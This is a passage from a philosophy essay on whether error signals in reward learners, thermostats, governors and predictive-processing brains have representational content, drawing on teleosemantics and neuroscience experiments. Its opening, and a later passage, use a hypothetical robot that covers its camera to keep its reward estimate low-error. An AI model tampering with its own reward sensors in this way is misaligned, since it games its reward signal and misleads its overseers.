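In the tampering case, the robot learns properly and accurately estimates the reward it gets when its camera is covered. On the extended theory, the estimate is about that reward, so the robot has made no mistake. A robot that could also detect grit through its wheels might be different. If it had learned that a clean floor goes with smooth wheels, the signal from its wheels would conflict with the one from its camera, and it could learn to stop relying on a covered camera.

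### What checks the error signal?

Buckner considers the objection that the theory is circular. An error is supposed to show that a representation has failed to match its content, but that content depends on how the agent will respond to errors. It might seem that the agent could detect a mistake only if it already knew the content or received information from the future.

Buckner replies that the agent compares its present predictions with its present input, never its representation with the final content. The animal by the pond needs to know only that the quacking it predicted has not occurred, not that the object is not a duck. Its representation of quacking gets its content from evolution or simpler learning, so the explanation is not circular. A single error is only evidence of a mistake, and the revision that follows may be wrong. But bad revisions tend to produce more errors, so in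 the long run learning usually settles on better ones.

That explains how *duck* gets its content, but if the signal that registers the missing quack represents an error, it needs content too. If its content also depended on the agent's ability to detect when it was false, the agent would need a second signal to detect errors in the first, a third to detect errors in the second, and so on without end.

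There are two ways to stop the regress. One is to deny that the detecting signal needs content. It may be enough that a mismatch between prediction and input causes a revision, just as a thermostat can switch off the heating without representing its own temperature reading as too high. Buckner's theory could then explain the content of *duck* without any represented error, although "detecting" a mistake would mean less than it seems to. The other is to treat the signal as a representation and, as Millikan or Shea does, derive its content from the function it has acquired by helping to correct predictions. The signal could then be false even if the agent could not find out.

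A system can still benefit from checking its error signal, even though the signal's content does not depend on such a check. Suppose the reward learner has a second circuit that performs the same subtraction. The main circuit has the fault that adds 0.2, so with rewards of 1 the estimate has settled at 1.2 and δ is zero. The second circuit gives −0.2. The disagreement shows that at least one circuit is wrong, though the learner would need further evidence to tell which. If both circuits work correctly but receive the same false reading of the reward, they will agree and the check will miss the error.

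Behaviour may not reveal a fault in the error signal. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1.1. If a learner's error signal is always 0.2 too high, its estimates will settle at 1.2 and 1.3. Both are wrong, but the learner still prefers the better lever. In Redish's model, however, the extra dopamine raises the estimate for the drug and not for the food, so the fault changes what the animal chooses.

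## Whether content explains anything: the job-description challenge and prediction-error units

If a mismatch can cause a revision without anything representing the mismatch, then attributing content to the error signal may only relabel a mechanism we already understand. William Ramsey raised this worry about representations in general in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Gładziejewski (2015) explains in *Predictive coding and representationalism* that Ramsey thinks many researchers will call almost any state a representation if it comes between a stimulus and a response. Ramsey's job-description challenge is to show how a state functions as a representation inside the system, for example by standing in for something, and not only as a link in a causal chain.

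Ramsey often compares a supposed representation with a familiar one, such as a fuel gauge, which varies with the fuel level and so informs the driver who reads it. Some cells in a frog's visual system similarly fire when a bug moves past, but Ramsey argues that they inform nobody and are simply one of the causes that lead from the bug to the snap of the tongue. A gun's firing pin likewise moves whenever someone pulls the trigger, and its function is to set off the cartridge, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

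The frog's state has content according to both Millikan's and Neander's theories. Ramsey can accept that such theories help to settle what a representation is about, but he denies that they show that the state is a representation. An error signal could therefore have a producer, a consumer and the right history, and still fail his challenge.

### Two machines that reduce a difference

Suppose a thermostat has a metal coil that bends as it warms, moving a pointer. The dial moves a marker along the pointer's path, and the heating runs while the pointer is on the cold side of the marker. With the dial at 20°C and the room at 18°C, the distance between pointer and marker corresponds to a difference of −2°C. This distance is an error signal because it varies with the difference between a target and an outcome. Yet we can explain how the device works just by tracing the causes. The cold air changes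 the shape of the coil, the coil moves the pointer, and the pointer's position switches on the heating.

The other machine is James Watt's centrifugal governor, which kept steam engines running at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. In a simple model, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where

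cos θ = g / (lΩ²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of each arm and Ω is the spindle's rate of rotation. With half-metre arms and a rate of 6 radians per second, θ is about 57°. If the spindle slows to 5 radians per second, the arms drop to about 38° and the valve opens.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared the centrifugal governor with an imaginary computer that does the same job. The computer measures the engine's speed and compares it with the desired speed, which produces an error signal. If the speeds differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change required and adjusts the valve. The governor makes no comparison. The angle at which its arms settle depends on the engine's speed, and the desired speed is set only by how the builder adjusted the linkage. Van Gelder concluded that a system can regulate itself without representing anything.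 Hutson (2021) reviews the argument in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*.

William Bechtel replied that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder had objected that correlation is not enough for representation, and that the angle and the speed do not even correlate properly, because the arms take time to respond. Bechtel answered that another part of the machine uses the angle as an indicator of speed, and that a lagging angle still represents the speed, though inaccurately. Van Gelder had also argued that the angle and the speed influence each other in a way too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel saw no reason why a representation could not interact continuously with what it represents.

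These replies show that the governor has something like a consumer, but Ramsey's complaint is that consumers of this kind are too easy to find. Hutson suggests that people hesitate to call the arms' angle a representation because the arms force the valve shut, when a representation should be useful for the information it carries. Hutson proposes that the angle still counts as one if we can separate its informational content from the particular mechanism, so that some other device could have done the same job. That test seems too weak, since an electric spark could do the job of the firing pin. Even if Bechtel is right, the arms represent a speed, and the governor has no separate state that could represent an error.

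### What could make an error signal more than a relay

Several features might distinguish a represented error from a link in a causal chain. The table compares the two machines with the simple reward learner.

| Feature | Thermostat | Governor | δ in the reward learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response varies with the size of the signal | No | Yes | Yes |
| The consumer can respond in different ways | No | No | No |
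| The system stores the signal for later use | No | No | No |
| A wrong signal helps explain failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The signal depends on comparison with a representation | Only if the dial setting is one | No | Yes, if the estimate is one |

A graded response is not enough to make a signal a representation, because the governor has one. Flexible use by a consumer is not enough either, although it looks more promising because a map is useful for many different journeys. Causes can also have different effects in different circumstances. Water in a pipe may turn a wheel or fill a tank, depending on which valves are open, and it represents neither. Flexibility matters more if the response to an error depends on what else the system represents, but that presupposes it has other representations.

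Storage is also easy to build. A heating controller could keep a running total of past errors. If the room has been 2, 1 and 1 degrees too cold at successive readings, the total is 4, and the controller runs the boiler harder than the latest reading alone would require. Engineers use such totals to remove small errors that would otherwise persist. It is not obvious that the total is a better candidate for having content than the thermostat's pointer.

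The neuroscientist John Krakauer has argued that real representations require a model that the system can use when it is cut off from the things modelled. Shea replies that this confuses how we can tell that a system has representations with what makes it the case that it has them. We need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not the path of a cannonball, yet the structures the theory describes are present in both cases. In the same way, Shea thinks, content exists in simple systems even where it explains little. But he does not find it everywhere. A frog whose brain has been destroyed can still wipe irritants off many parts of its body. If it does so through direct reflexes, it achieves a flexible result without representing anything.

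Content has more to explain when a system fails. Suppose a lamp warms the thermostat's coil to 22°C while the rest of the room is at 17°C. The heating stays off, and we can explain this by saying that the thermostat misrepresented the room as warm enough. The same explanation covers cases where sunlight or a bent pointer has the same effect, and it distinguishes all of them from a broken boiler. But a sceptic can explain as much without mentioning content, by saying that the pointer was in the wrong place for a room at 17°C.

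The sceptic's version is harder to apply to δ, because no single value of δ is right for a given reward. We can't say what is wrong with a false δ without mentioning the estimate. The estimate also seems to work as a stand-in, since the rat chooses a lever before any reward arrives, based on how much reward each lever is likely to bring.

δ does a similar job to the notices that hydrographic offices send ships to correct their nautical charts. A notice might report that a buoy lies 200 metres north of its charted position, and the navigator then changes the chart. The notice is about an error in another representation and is used to correct it. The update step cannot read δ as a navigator reads a notice, but it uses δ to correct a stored quantity on which later choices depend.

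A signal can depend on the difference between two quantities without correcting a representation. A pair of scales tips according to the difference between two weights, but neither weight represents anything. δ corrects a representation, as a notice to mariners corrects a chart, only if the estimate is a representation. If the estimate were merely a physical quantity that made one choice more likely than another, δ would have no representation to correct.

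### Predictions down, errors up

Predictive processing extends this kind of comparison to perception and action in general. According to the theory, the brain predicts its sensory input using a generative model, which is a model of the causes of that input. The model has several levels. Low levels deal with small details and fast changes, such as which receptors will be active in the next moment. High levels deal with larger and slower patterns, such as, in one of Pain and Mann's examples, how a friend's temperament might change after the birth of a first child.

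Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and any difference between the predicted and actual activity travels upwards as an error. Suppose a level predicts an activity of 7 below it and the actual activity is 10. It receives an error of 3 and revises its model so that the prediction becomes 9. It then passes the remaining error of 1 to the level above, which revises its own model to reduce it. A prediction-error unit would be a neuron, or a group of neurons, that carries one of these differences.

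The theory also weights errors by the estimated precision, or reliability, of the input. If the weight is 1 in daylight and 0.2 in fog, an error of 3 becomes 0.6 in fog, so unreliable input causes less revision.

On this theory, the brain can reduce an error in two ways. Suppose you wake at night and see what looks like a sinister figure in the corner. You predict that turning on the light will give you a better view, so you turn it on. The brain produces this action by predicting how it will feel and moving the body until the input matches, which is called active inference. The light reveals a pile of clothes on a chair. This input does not match the hypothesis of a sinister figure, so the brain adopts a new hypothesis, which is called perceptual inference.

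### The map and its corrections

Gładziejewski argues that generative models meet Ramsey's challenge because they function as maps do. A map's structure resembles that of the terrain. If one point on the map is closer to a second than to a third, the same is true of the corresponding places. More generally, one thing structurally resembles another if we can pair at least some of its parts with parts of the other so that relations among the first set of parts match relations among the second set.

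The relations in a generative model are causal and probabilistic rather than spatial. A variable for tigers might predict stripes and roars because real tigers tend to produce them. Its links to other variables would match the way tigers affect other things, and its prior probability would match how often the animal meets a real tiger rather than a plush toy.

Resemblance alone does not make something a representation, because a key's shape matches its lock and nobody takes the key to represent the lock. Gładziejewski therefore requires three further features, which a map illustrates. A map guides action, and the action tends to succeed because the map resembles the terrain. It is detachable, since someone in Europe can use it to plan a walk through Tokyo. And its users can discover its errors by getting lost, without an independent view of the terrain. He argues that generative models guide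 active inference, anticipate what has not happened yet, and produce large prediction errors when they are badly wrong, as when someone mistakes a tiger for a toy and tries to hug it. He grants that it is an open question how far these models can work without input from the world.

Gładziejewski's argument is about the models, and it gives less reason to count the error units as representations. A unit whose activity varies with a single mismatch has little structure that could resemble anything, and it is useful mainly while that mismatch lasts. By itself, it looks more like the frog's bug detector than like a map. Gładziejewski describes the world's influence on perception, which the error signal carries, as "merely corrective".

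He does hold that the size of the error signifies to the system how far it has misrepresented the world, although the sign is fallible. The brain might miscalculate the difference between prediction and input, so an action could fail even though the model was right. But a fallible sign need not be a representation. A fever is a fallible sign of infection, and a fever without an infection is not false. As with Buckner's theory, a system might detect its errors in the sense that mismatches lead to revisions, without having any state that represents those errors. We need another argument to show that the error units have content.

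### Pain and Mann's error units

Pain and Mann accept that models represent by structural resemblance, and they use Millikan's theory for the signals that pass between models. They stress that the receiver of such a signal cannot observe the state on which its success partly depends. They hold that if the receiver does better by responding to the signal, only a relation between the signal and that state can fully explain the improvement.

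For prediction errors, the lower level is the sender and the higher level is the receiver. Both have the function of minimising long-term prediction error. The error signal has an indicative relation to the size of the difference between what the higher level predicted and what the lower level received. In the numerical example, a signal of 3 is correct because the prediction was 7 and the input was 10. The signal also has a directive relation to what the higher level should do, which is either update its model or change the world so that future errors are smaller.

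Pain and Mann then extend Shea's argument that δ is a metarepresentation. When the error signal correctly indicates how far a prediction was wrong, the update leads to better predictions, so the signal's relation to the content of the prediction explains the success. The argument needs one change, because δ concerns a stored estimate, whereas the signal in predictive processing concerns the prediction and not the whole model that produced it. Otherwise, Pain and Mann see the reward learner as a very simple case of the same arrangement, which tracks one quantity instead of the many tracked by a predictive hierarchy.

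When predictions travel downwards, the higher level is the sender, even though it is further from the world than the level it informs. To explain how this can work, Pain and Mann compare the higher level to a housebound analyst who receives letters from many forgetful servants and, by combining them, may come to know more than any one servant. They also argue that error signals keep a model accurate but do not give it content. On their view, content comes from resemblance, and evolution may have provided a rough resemblance before any learning began. The model could then represent something before error signals had corrected it, so the metarepresentation would not have to come first.

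Weighting errors by precision complicates the indicative content. An error of 3 in fog and an error of 0.6 in daylight both produce a weighted signal of 0.6, so the signal cannot indicate the size of the mismatch unless the higher level also has access to the weight. The signal might instead represent the mismatch weighted by the input's reliability, or the brain might have a separate, unweighted signal with the content that Pain and Mann propose.

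In the sinister figure case, they give both the predictions and the error signals the content *there is a sinister figure*. That content is false, because the corner contains only clothes, but on their general account an error signal that correctly registers a mismatch is true. The general account seems better, because it gives the signal a correctness condition that does not depend on whether the current hypothesis is true.

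These signals have an advantage over δ in the simple reward learner, because the same error can lead either to a revised prediction or to a movement, depending on what else is happening in the hierarchy. Suppose a rat is about to press a lever, and its brain predicts the feel of a lever already pressed. The prediction is false at first, and the error signal correctly registers the mismatch. If the brain revised the prediction, the rat would never press the lever. Instead, the prediction stays fixed and the rat moves.

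Pain and Mann's evidence that contents of this kind are useful in explanation is less direct. They discuss an experiment by Kiani and Shadlen in which monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. The monkeys earned juice only if they answered correctly, but they could instead take a sure reward about 80% as large, and they tended to do so when the judgement was difficult. If they wanted as much juice as possible, they should have chosen the sure reward whenever their chance of being right was below 80%. An explanation along these lines refers to represented rewards and degrees of certainty. It supports a role for content in explaining choices but does not involve error units.

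### Is the brain only coupled to the world?

Critics such as Hutto think we can describe a predictive brain much as van Gelder described the governor. On this kind of reading, a prior is a bias that makes some patterns of brain activity more likely than others, rather than an assumption about the world. An error unit is a route by which sensory input pushes the brain from one pattern to another. A complete set of equations for how the brain acts on the world through the body, and how the world acts on the brain through the senses, would predict everything the animal does without mentioning truth or falsity.

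*Anti-representationalism and the dynamical stance* (2000) divides anti-representationalism into a claim about what exists and a claim about knowledge and explanation. It applies a teleological definition of representation to several models that had inspired the critics, and gives reason to reject the claim that such systems contain no representations. It is harder to say what we gain by mentioning those representations. Frances Egan has made a similar point against Shea, arguing that contents explain nothing on his account.

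One reply is that equations for behaviour can leave out the mechanism. The reward learner and the machine that follows the nine-tenths recipe behave identically, but only the reward learner has a state for the difference between actual and predicted reward. The critics can fairly answer that they would add such a state to their equations if researchers found one, and that it would still be just another variable.

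Describing the coupling would then explain how the error unit affects the higher level, but not why its effects tend to improve the predictions. They do so because the unit's activity has matched the difference between prediction and input. If a critic accepts this explanation but refuses to call the match content, the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "content". A critic who rejects the explanation needs another account of why the same revision is useful after some signals and harmful after others.

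Content may also help researchers to find the relevant states. *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* discusses an argument by Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies that neuroscientists can identify vehicles only by first assuming what they represent, since they look for activity that correlates with some feature of the stimulus or behaviour. The reply accepts that researchers have to look for such a feature. This makes content useful to researchers, but it doesn't meet Ramsey's challenge, which concerns what a state does inside the animal. Researchers could also find a gun's firing pin by looking for a part whose movement correlates with the trigger's, even though the pin's job isn't to represent the trigger.

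### Is minimising error too easy?

The critics can also attack the function Pain and Mann rely on. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, describe the Watt governor in terms of active inference. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* similarly argues that we could say a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true, but that it is simpler to describe the device as a feedback control system. If even these machines minimise prediction error, doing so can hardly be a mark of representation.

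*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) answers that being a model is different from having one. A governor can be a model of its environment to an outside observer, who can treat its movements as inferences. A brain has a model if it implements a generative model and uses it to make predictions. The paper suggests that saying a system has a model is justified when it leads to new, testable predictions. For error units, one such prediction is that exciting a unit artificially should cause a revision even though the input matched what the brain predicted. Calling the governor's movements inferences yields no comparable prediction, because the governor has no separate error state to excite.

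The reply also helps with functions. An observer can describe any regulator as minimising some error, but Millikan's theory requires that the system's parts exist because they minimised that error. Watt's governors exist because they kept engines at a steady speed, and the prediction errors in Baltieri and colleagues' account played no part in why they exist.

Another problem is how much the function covers. Pain and Mann follow the philosopher Jakob Hohwy in treating long-term error minimisation and accurate representation of the world as equivalent in practice. The robot that covered its camera suggests that a system can achieve the first without the second, because it had very small errors and no information about the floor. An animal could similarly avoid most visual errors by keeping its eyes shut.

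Gładziejewski's version of the theory has an answer for animals, because it holds that evolution has given them expectations they can meet only by staying alive, such as the expectation of being fed. Minimising error is therefore not an end in itself. An animal that kept its eyes shut would soon be hungry, and closing its eyes would not remove that error. This makes accuracy useful in the long run, but it also makes the function of the error signal depend on facts about survival as well as the arithmetic of prediction and error, which teleosemantics can readily accept.

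Some uncertainty about content remains even if the models and error units have the right functions. *Moderate Predictive Processing* argues that the two sides disagree more about what generative models represent than about what job they do, and it recommends caution because the theory does not settle the question. If it is unclear whether a prediction is about a tiger or only about patterns of activity on the retina, it is equally unclear what an error in that prediction is about, although an error unit might still correctly register that the prediction was too low by 3.

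Pain and Mann do not consider it settled that the brain contains such hierarchies, and whether the cortex has separate error neurons is a further empirical question. If it does, and if higher levels use their signals sometimes to revise a model and sometimes to guide action, then an error unit has a function that the thermostat's pointer and the governor's arms lack. It helps keep accurate a model that the animal relies on when it cannot yet observe what the model is about. Whether the unit's signals are true or false would help explain why that model gets better or worse. But if the brain reduces its errors as the governor does, without a state that stands for the difference, then no vehicle carries this content, even if an observer can describe the whole process as prediction.

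## Explicit, implicit and tacit error

A pocket calculator adds correctly without looking up any laws of arithmetic, yet some philosophers would say it represents those laws. If they are right, a system might also represent its errors without a separate state for them. Daniel Dennett's 1982 essay "Styles of Mental Representation", the usual starting point, distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation.

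Dennett, quoted in Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000), defines information as explicit in a system if the relevant place in the system contains a physical object that has a meaning, and the system has a mechanism that can read it. Information is implicit if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. For example, a system that explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears (Spitzer 2016, *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*). A system represents something tacitly if it works in accordance with it, although no state of the system explicitly represents or implies it. Dennett's example is a calculator, which explicitly represents the numbers you type in, the answer and some intermediate results, but represents the laws of arithmetic only tacitly, because its engineers designed circuits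 that obey them.

The reward learner represents things implicitly, explicitly and tacitly. When it expects 0.5 and receives 1, the estimate and the reward together imply an error of 0.5, so the error is implicit. Subtracting the estimate from the reward then makes the error explicit. The rule that the estimate should move towards each reward is tacit, because the learner follows the rule but has no state that expresses it.

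### Two rules with the same results

If V is the stored estimate, r the reward and α (alpha) the learning rate, the reward learner follows the rule

new V = V + α(r − V)

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain V gives

new V = (1 − α)V + αr

which is the nine-tenths recipe in symbols. With V at 0.5, r at 1 and α at 0.1, the two rules take different routes to 0.55.

| Operation | V + α(r − V) | (1 − α)V + αr |
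|---|---|---|
| First | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Second | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Third | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55 |

A machine that follows the first rule, the subtracting machine, has a state with the value 0.5 because the reward exceeded the estimate by 0.5. The averaging machine, which follows the second rule, has no such state. It passes through 0.45, which will also be the size of the error on the next trial if the reward is 1 again, but this match is a coincidence. On that next trial it passes through 0.495, while the error on the trial after that, with the same reward, is 0.405.

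Dennett also calls some information "potentially explicit", meaning that the system could derive it. The error is implicit in the averaging machine while the machine holds both the estimate and the reward. The error is not potentially explicit, because the machine has no circuit for subtraction. The machine could even shrink its estimate to 0.45 before the reward arrives, and so never hold the old estimate and the reward at the same time.

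The change in the averaging machine's estimate still varies with the error. The estimate rises by 0.05, a tenth of the error. But no part of the machine responds to that rise, because only the new value makes a difference when the machine next uses the estimate.

### What behaviour can show

The two machines make the same choices after any series of rewards, so no experiment on their ordinary behaviour could show which one has a state for the error. This affects the evidence from blocking, such as an animal's failure to learn about a light added to a familiar tone. Psychologists have often taken blocking to show that animals learn from prediction errors. In the subtracting machine, the tone already predicts the reward of 1, so the error is zero and the estimate for the light stays at zero.

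An averaging machine can get the same answer without comparing the reward with the total prediction. It takes nine tenths of the old estimate for the light (0), adds a tenth of the reward (0.1), and subtracts a tenth of the estimate for the tone (0.1), which gives 0. So blocking is good evidence that an animal learns as if from an error, but not that it has an internal state for the error.

We can learn more by damaging the machines. If we cut the subtracting machine's last connection to the store, its estimate stays at 0.5. If the averaging machine loses the reward's contribution, its estimate falls to 0.45, then 0.405, and eventually nearly to zero. If it loses the step that shrinks the old estimate, its estimate rises to 0.6, then 0.7, and keeps rising. But some faults look the same from outside. Adding 0.2 to the error in the subtracting machine produces an estimate of 0.57, and so does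 adding 0.2 to the reward in the averaging machine.

More varied behaviour can also make an explicit error more likely. Suppose that after a surprising reward an animal learns faster, explores more and looks around for a cause, all in proportion to how surprising the reward was. One state for the error could drive all three responses, whereas an animal without one would need a separate arrangement for each. This is a reason to look for such a state, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Nor does it prove this if an observer can calculate the error from recorded brain activity, since anyone who could read V and r in the averaging machine could do the subtraction.

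### Having a vehicle and being easy to use

Dennett's definition of "explicit" requires a mechanism that can read the object but does not limit how much work the reading may take. "The fifth root of 3125" refers to the number 5, but most people would have to do arithmetic to find that out. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued in 1990 that explicitness depends on how quickly a system can use information. He proposed a limit of constant time, meaning that the time needed does not grow with the size of the problem.

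Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, reports that Kirsh still seems to require a distinct vehicle. The philosopher Andy Clark goes further and treats ease of use for a variety of purposes as sufficient for explicitness. On Clark's view, information stored in a neural network's connection weights can be explicit because the network can use it readily, even though each weight helps to store many things at once.

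An error can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Suppose the subtracting machine records the error from each of a million trials in an unsorted log. Each error has its own entry, but finding the one from a particular trial could take a million steps. Now suppose the averaging machine has a fast subtraction circuit that is switched off. The machine could compute the error in one step, but no state carries the error until the circuit runs.

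Steiner objects to Clark's view that being accessible is different from being accessed. Ease of use also seems the wrong test for information that only one part of a system can use. Information in the early stages of vision, for example, may have its own vehicle and effects without being available for anything else. δ in the reward learner is similar, since only the update step uses it. On Steiner's definition, a system explicitly represents something at a given time if it contains a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The structure need not have neat boundaries. Two vehicles can share some neurons, as long as the same whole set does not carry two contents at once.

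This definition suits teleosemantics because it refers to functions. It also separates the vehicle from how much the system can do with it. An account of error signals has to start with the vehicle, because an error that a system could calculate but hasn't cannot be false on a particular trial or cause a wrong update.

### Content without a vehicle

Teleosemantics may not require a separate vehicle for every content. Chandler uses biological function to explain tacit beliefs and desires. Dennett reports a programmer's remark that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no state in the program represented doing so. Chandler calls this a tacit desire, because the program's behaviour has the function of bringing the queen out. On this account, a system tacitly believes that a condition holds when some of its behaviour needs the condition in order to work properly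 and no state in the system has the function of checking it. Planets don't tacitly believe Kepler's laws, because following an orbit has no function.

On this account, even the averaging machine has a tacit belief that future rewards will resemble recent ones, because its rule works properly only if they do and no part of it checks whether they do. But that belief is the same on every trial, whereas the error may be 0.5 on one trial and −0.2 on the next. For the machine's response to suit the error, something in the machine has to vary with the error. A learner could tacitly represent that its estimates are sometimes wrong, since revising them would otherwise be pointless, but not how wrong the latest one was.

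Spitzer defends tacit representation on different grounds, arguing that the calculator's circuits meet Dretske's two conditions because they carry information about how to do arithmetic and have the function of carrying it. The claim that they carry information relies on an everyday sense of "information". In Dretske's stricter sense, a state carries information by varying with what it is about, and the laws of arithmetic never vary. It is also unclear what would make a circuit false. A badly wired calculator gives false answers, but the wiring itself seems faulty rather than false.

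Although the averaging machine's response depends on both V and r, they do not jointly represent the error, because the machine uses them separately. We can explain why its estimates improve by saying that V matched past rewards and r matched the latest one, and saying that the pair also represents the gap adds nothing. In the subtracting machine, the size of the revision depends on V and r only through δ, so any full explanation of why the revision helps must include the match between δ and the gap. A represented error therefore needs something that varies with the error, though not necessarily a separate neuron, and a consumer that responds to it.

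### Two theories of how the cortex learns

In artificial networks with many layers, backpropagation calculates an error term for each unit by working backwards from the error at the output. A real synapse, the junction where one neuron acts on another, can respond only to signals that reach it. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, divide models of how the brain could learn under this constraint into two classes. In explicit-error models, which include predictive coding, some neurons carry the difference between a prediction and the signal that arrives. In temporal-error models, the error exists only as a difference in the same neurons' activity between two times.

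The simplest temporal-error model, as Whittington and Bogacz describe it, resembles the averaging rule. In the one-weight network, training raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.9. The increase was the error (the target of 3 minus the output of 1) multiplied by the input of 2 and the learning rate of 0.1. The same change can happen in two parts. While the network is making its prediction, the weight falls by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. When the target arrives and replaces the output, the weight rises by 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. The weight still ends at 0.9, but no step calculates 3 − 1. A drawback is that the synapse must weaken in one phase and strengthen in the other, so it needs a signal that indicates the phase. Whittington and Bogacz suggest that rhythms in brain activity might provide it.

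*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) argues that the cortex learns roughly by comparing two phases of activity, a prediction and then an outcome. Comparing two phases goes back to a 1985 network called the Boltzmann machine, and O'Reilly showed in 1996 how it could approximate backpropagation. In the current theory, the two phases alternate in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the cortex. Many ordinary inputs from higher areas of the cortex first produce a prediction there. A few very strong inputs from lower areas, which fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, then impose the outcome. The pulvinar neurons show the prediction and then the outcome, without subtracting one from the other, and any change spreads back through the cortex. If the prediction was right, their activity doesn't change, so there is nothing to learn.

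Each synapse then follows the rule

Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

where Δw is the change in its strength, x is the activity of the sending neuron and y that of the receiving neuron. The plus sign marks the outcome phase and the minus sign the prediction phase. If both neurons go from 1 to 2, the result is 4 − 1 = 3 and the synapse strengthens. If both go from 2 to 1, the result is −3. If they stay at 2, it is zero, however active they are.

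### The evidence for error neurons

O'Reilly says there is no significant evidence that the cortex separates its neurons and pathways as explicit-error models require. Some experiments on mice suggest otherwise. In a 2012 study by Georg Keller and colleagues, mice ran through a virtual tunnel whose walls moved past at a speed that matched their running. When the walls briefly froze while a mouse was still running, some neurons in its visual cortex responded strongly. They responded much less when the same image froze during a replay that was not linked to the mouse's running.

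Running can make visual neurons more responsive, so this comparison is not conclusive. But in 2020, Rebecca Jordan and Keller recorded voltages inside individual neurons. In the upper layers of the visual cortex, running and visual motion pushed the voltage in opposite directions, as expected if the neurons subtract one from the other. Jordan and Keller found no sign of subtraction in the deeper layers. This difference between layers is some evidence of the division of labour that O'Reilly doubts.

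O'Reilly argues that the brain's weaker responses to expected events, which supporters of predictive coding often cite, could be due to neurons adapting to repeated input. That may be true of many experiments, but adaptation does not easily explain a neuron that fires more when the motion stops. O'Reilly also argues that neurons in higher areas represent the stimulus itself, whereas standard predictive coding sends only errors upwards. But predictive coding networks also contain what Whittington and Bogacz call value nodes, which represent the current best guess, so neurons that represent the stimulus do not rule the theory out.

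Theorists also continue to develop models with separate error signals. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* describes a newer theory of how the cortex learns patterns such as speech and music, with forward and backward pathways for signals and errors. *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) finds that a synapse in such models updates correctly only when its input and error signal overlap in time. If an input lasts 50 milliseconds and the error arrives 25 milliseconds late, learning is about half as strong. To learn reliably, the simulated synapses needed traces of recent activity that lasted for seconds. But finding such traces would not decide between the theories, because O'Reilly accepts them too, for a separate and faster kind of learning.

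The mouse recordings make error neurons plausible in one part of the cortex. But they do not show what uses the neurons' signals, and on a consumer-based theory, we must know that to determine what the signals mean.

### Changing the rate halfway

Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested whether synapses respond to changes in activity as O'Reilly's theory predicts. They used slices of hippocampus from young mice. In each trial they stimulated the incoming fibres for two consecutive 100-millisecond periods, each at either 25 or 50 pulses per second. They also injected a weak or strong current into the receiving neuron, so that its activity would rise and fall with the input. After ten repetitions they waited about half an hour, then measured how much the strength of the neuron's response to a test pulse had changed.

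| First half | Second half | Response afterwards (1 = no change) | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 50 per second | 1.42 | 12 |
| 50 per second | 25 per second | 0.73 | 18 |
| 25 per second | 25 per second | 1.12 | 12 |
| 50 per second | 50 per second | 1.09 | 11 |

The rising pattern strengthened the synapses and the falling pattern weakened them. Neither constant rate had a statistically significant effect. On the traditional Hebbian view, a synapse strengthens when both of its neurons are very active, so the constant high rate should have strengthened the synapses most.

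The contrast between rising and falling patterns is the most convincing result, because the total stimulation was the same and only the order differed. The evidence that constant rates have no effect is weaker. The rising group's average exceeded each constant group's by about 0.3, less than twice the standard error of the difference, so a small effect of constant activity remains possible. The researchers always changed the input and the receiving neuron together, so they did not test whether the product of the two matters, as the formula requires. The receiving neurons often fired less than intended. The theory is mainly about the neocortex, although its supporters also apply it to this part of the hippocampus.

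### Can a change be a vehicle?

In English, a speaker can turn "You're leaving" into a question by raising the pitch at the end. The rise carries part of the meaning, although neither pitch carries it alone and the rise does not exist at any single moment. A rise in a neuron's firing over 200 milliseconds could be a vehicle in the same sense. Its producer would be the circuit that delivers the prediction and then the outcome, and its consumer would be the synapse. The rise could also be false. If a sudden noise raised the neuron's firing halfway through a cycle in which the prediction was correct, the synapse would strengthen when it should have stayed the same.

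O'Reilly nevertheless calls the error in this theory implicit, and Jang and colleagues contrast it with the error that dopamine neurons carry explicitly in their firing rates. There is good reason for caution, because the averaging machine's response also depends on the difference between two quantities, yet its estimates improve without any state for the error. Synapses strengthen after a rise and weaken after a fall, which shows that they too learn as if from a difference.

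Processes inside the synapse could resolve this question. Jang and colleagues suggest that CaMKII, an enzyme that strengthens the synapse, competes there with DAPK1, an enzyme that weakens it. If CaMKII follows recent activity more quickly than DAPK1 does, the balance between them will depend on whether activity has risen or fallen. Suppose activity rises from 25 to 50, and CaMKII follows 90% of the change while DAPK1 follows only half. Their levels are then 47.5 and 37.5, a difference of 10. After a fall from 50 to 25, they are 27.5 and 37.5, a difference of −10, and after constant activity they are equal. The researchers have not yet tested whether the enzymes differ in speed.

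If the enzymes compete for the same binding sites, and the outcome determines how the synapse changes, then the synapse contains a state that varies with the error and a mechanism that responds to that state. The error would be implicit in the neuron's firing rates but explicit in the synapse, a few thousandths of a millimetre away. If the enzymes act on the synapse separately and their effects add up, the synapse works like the averaging machine and can learn correctly from its errors without representing them.

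## Who uses the error signal in machine learning systems

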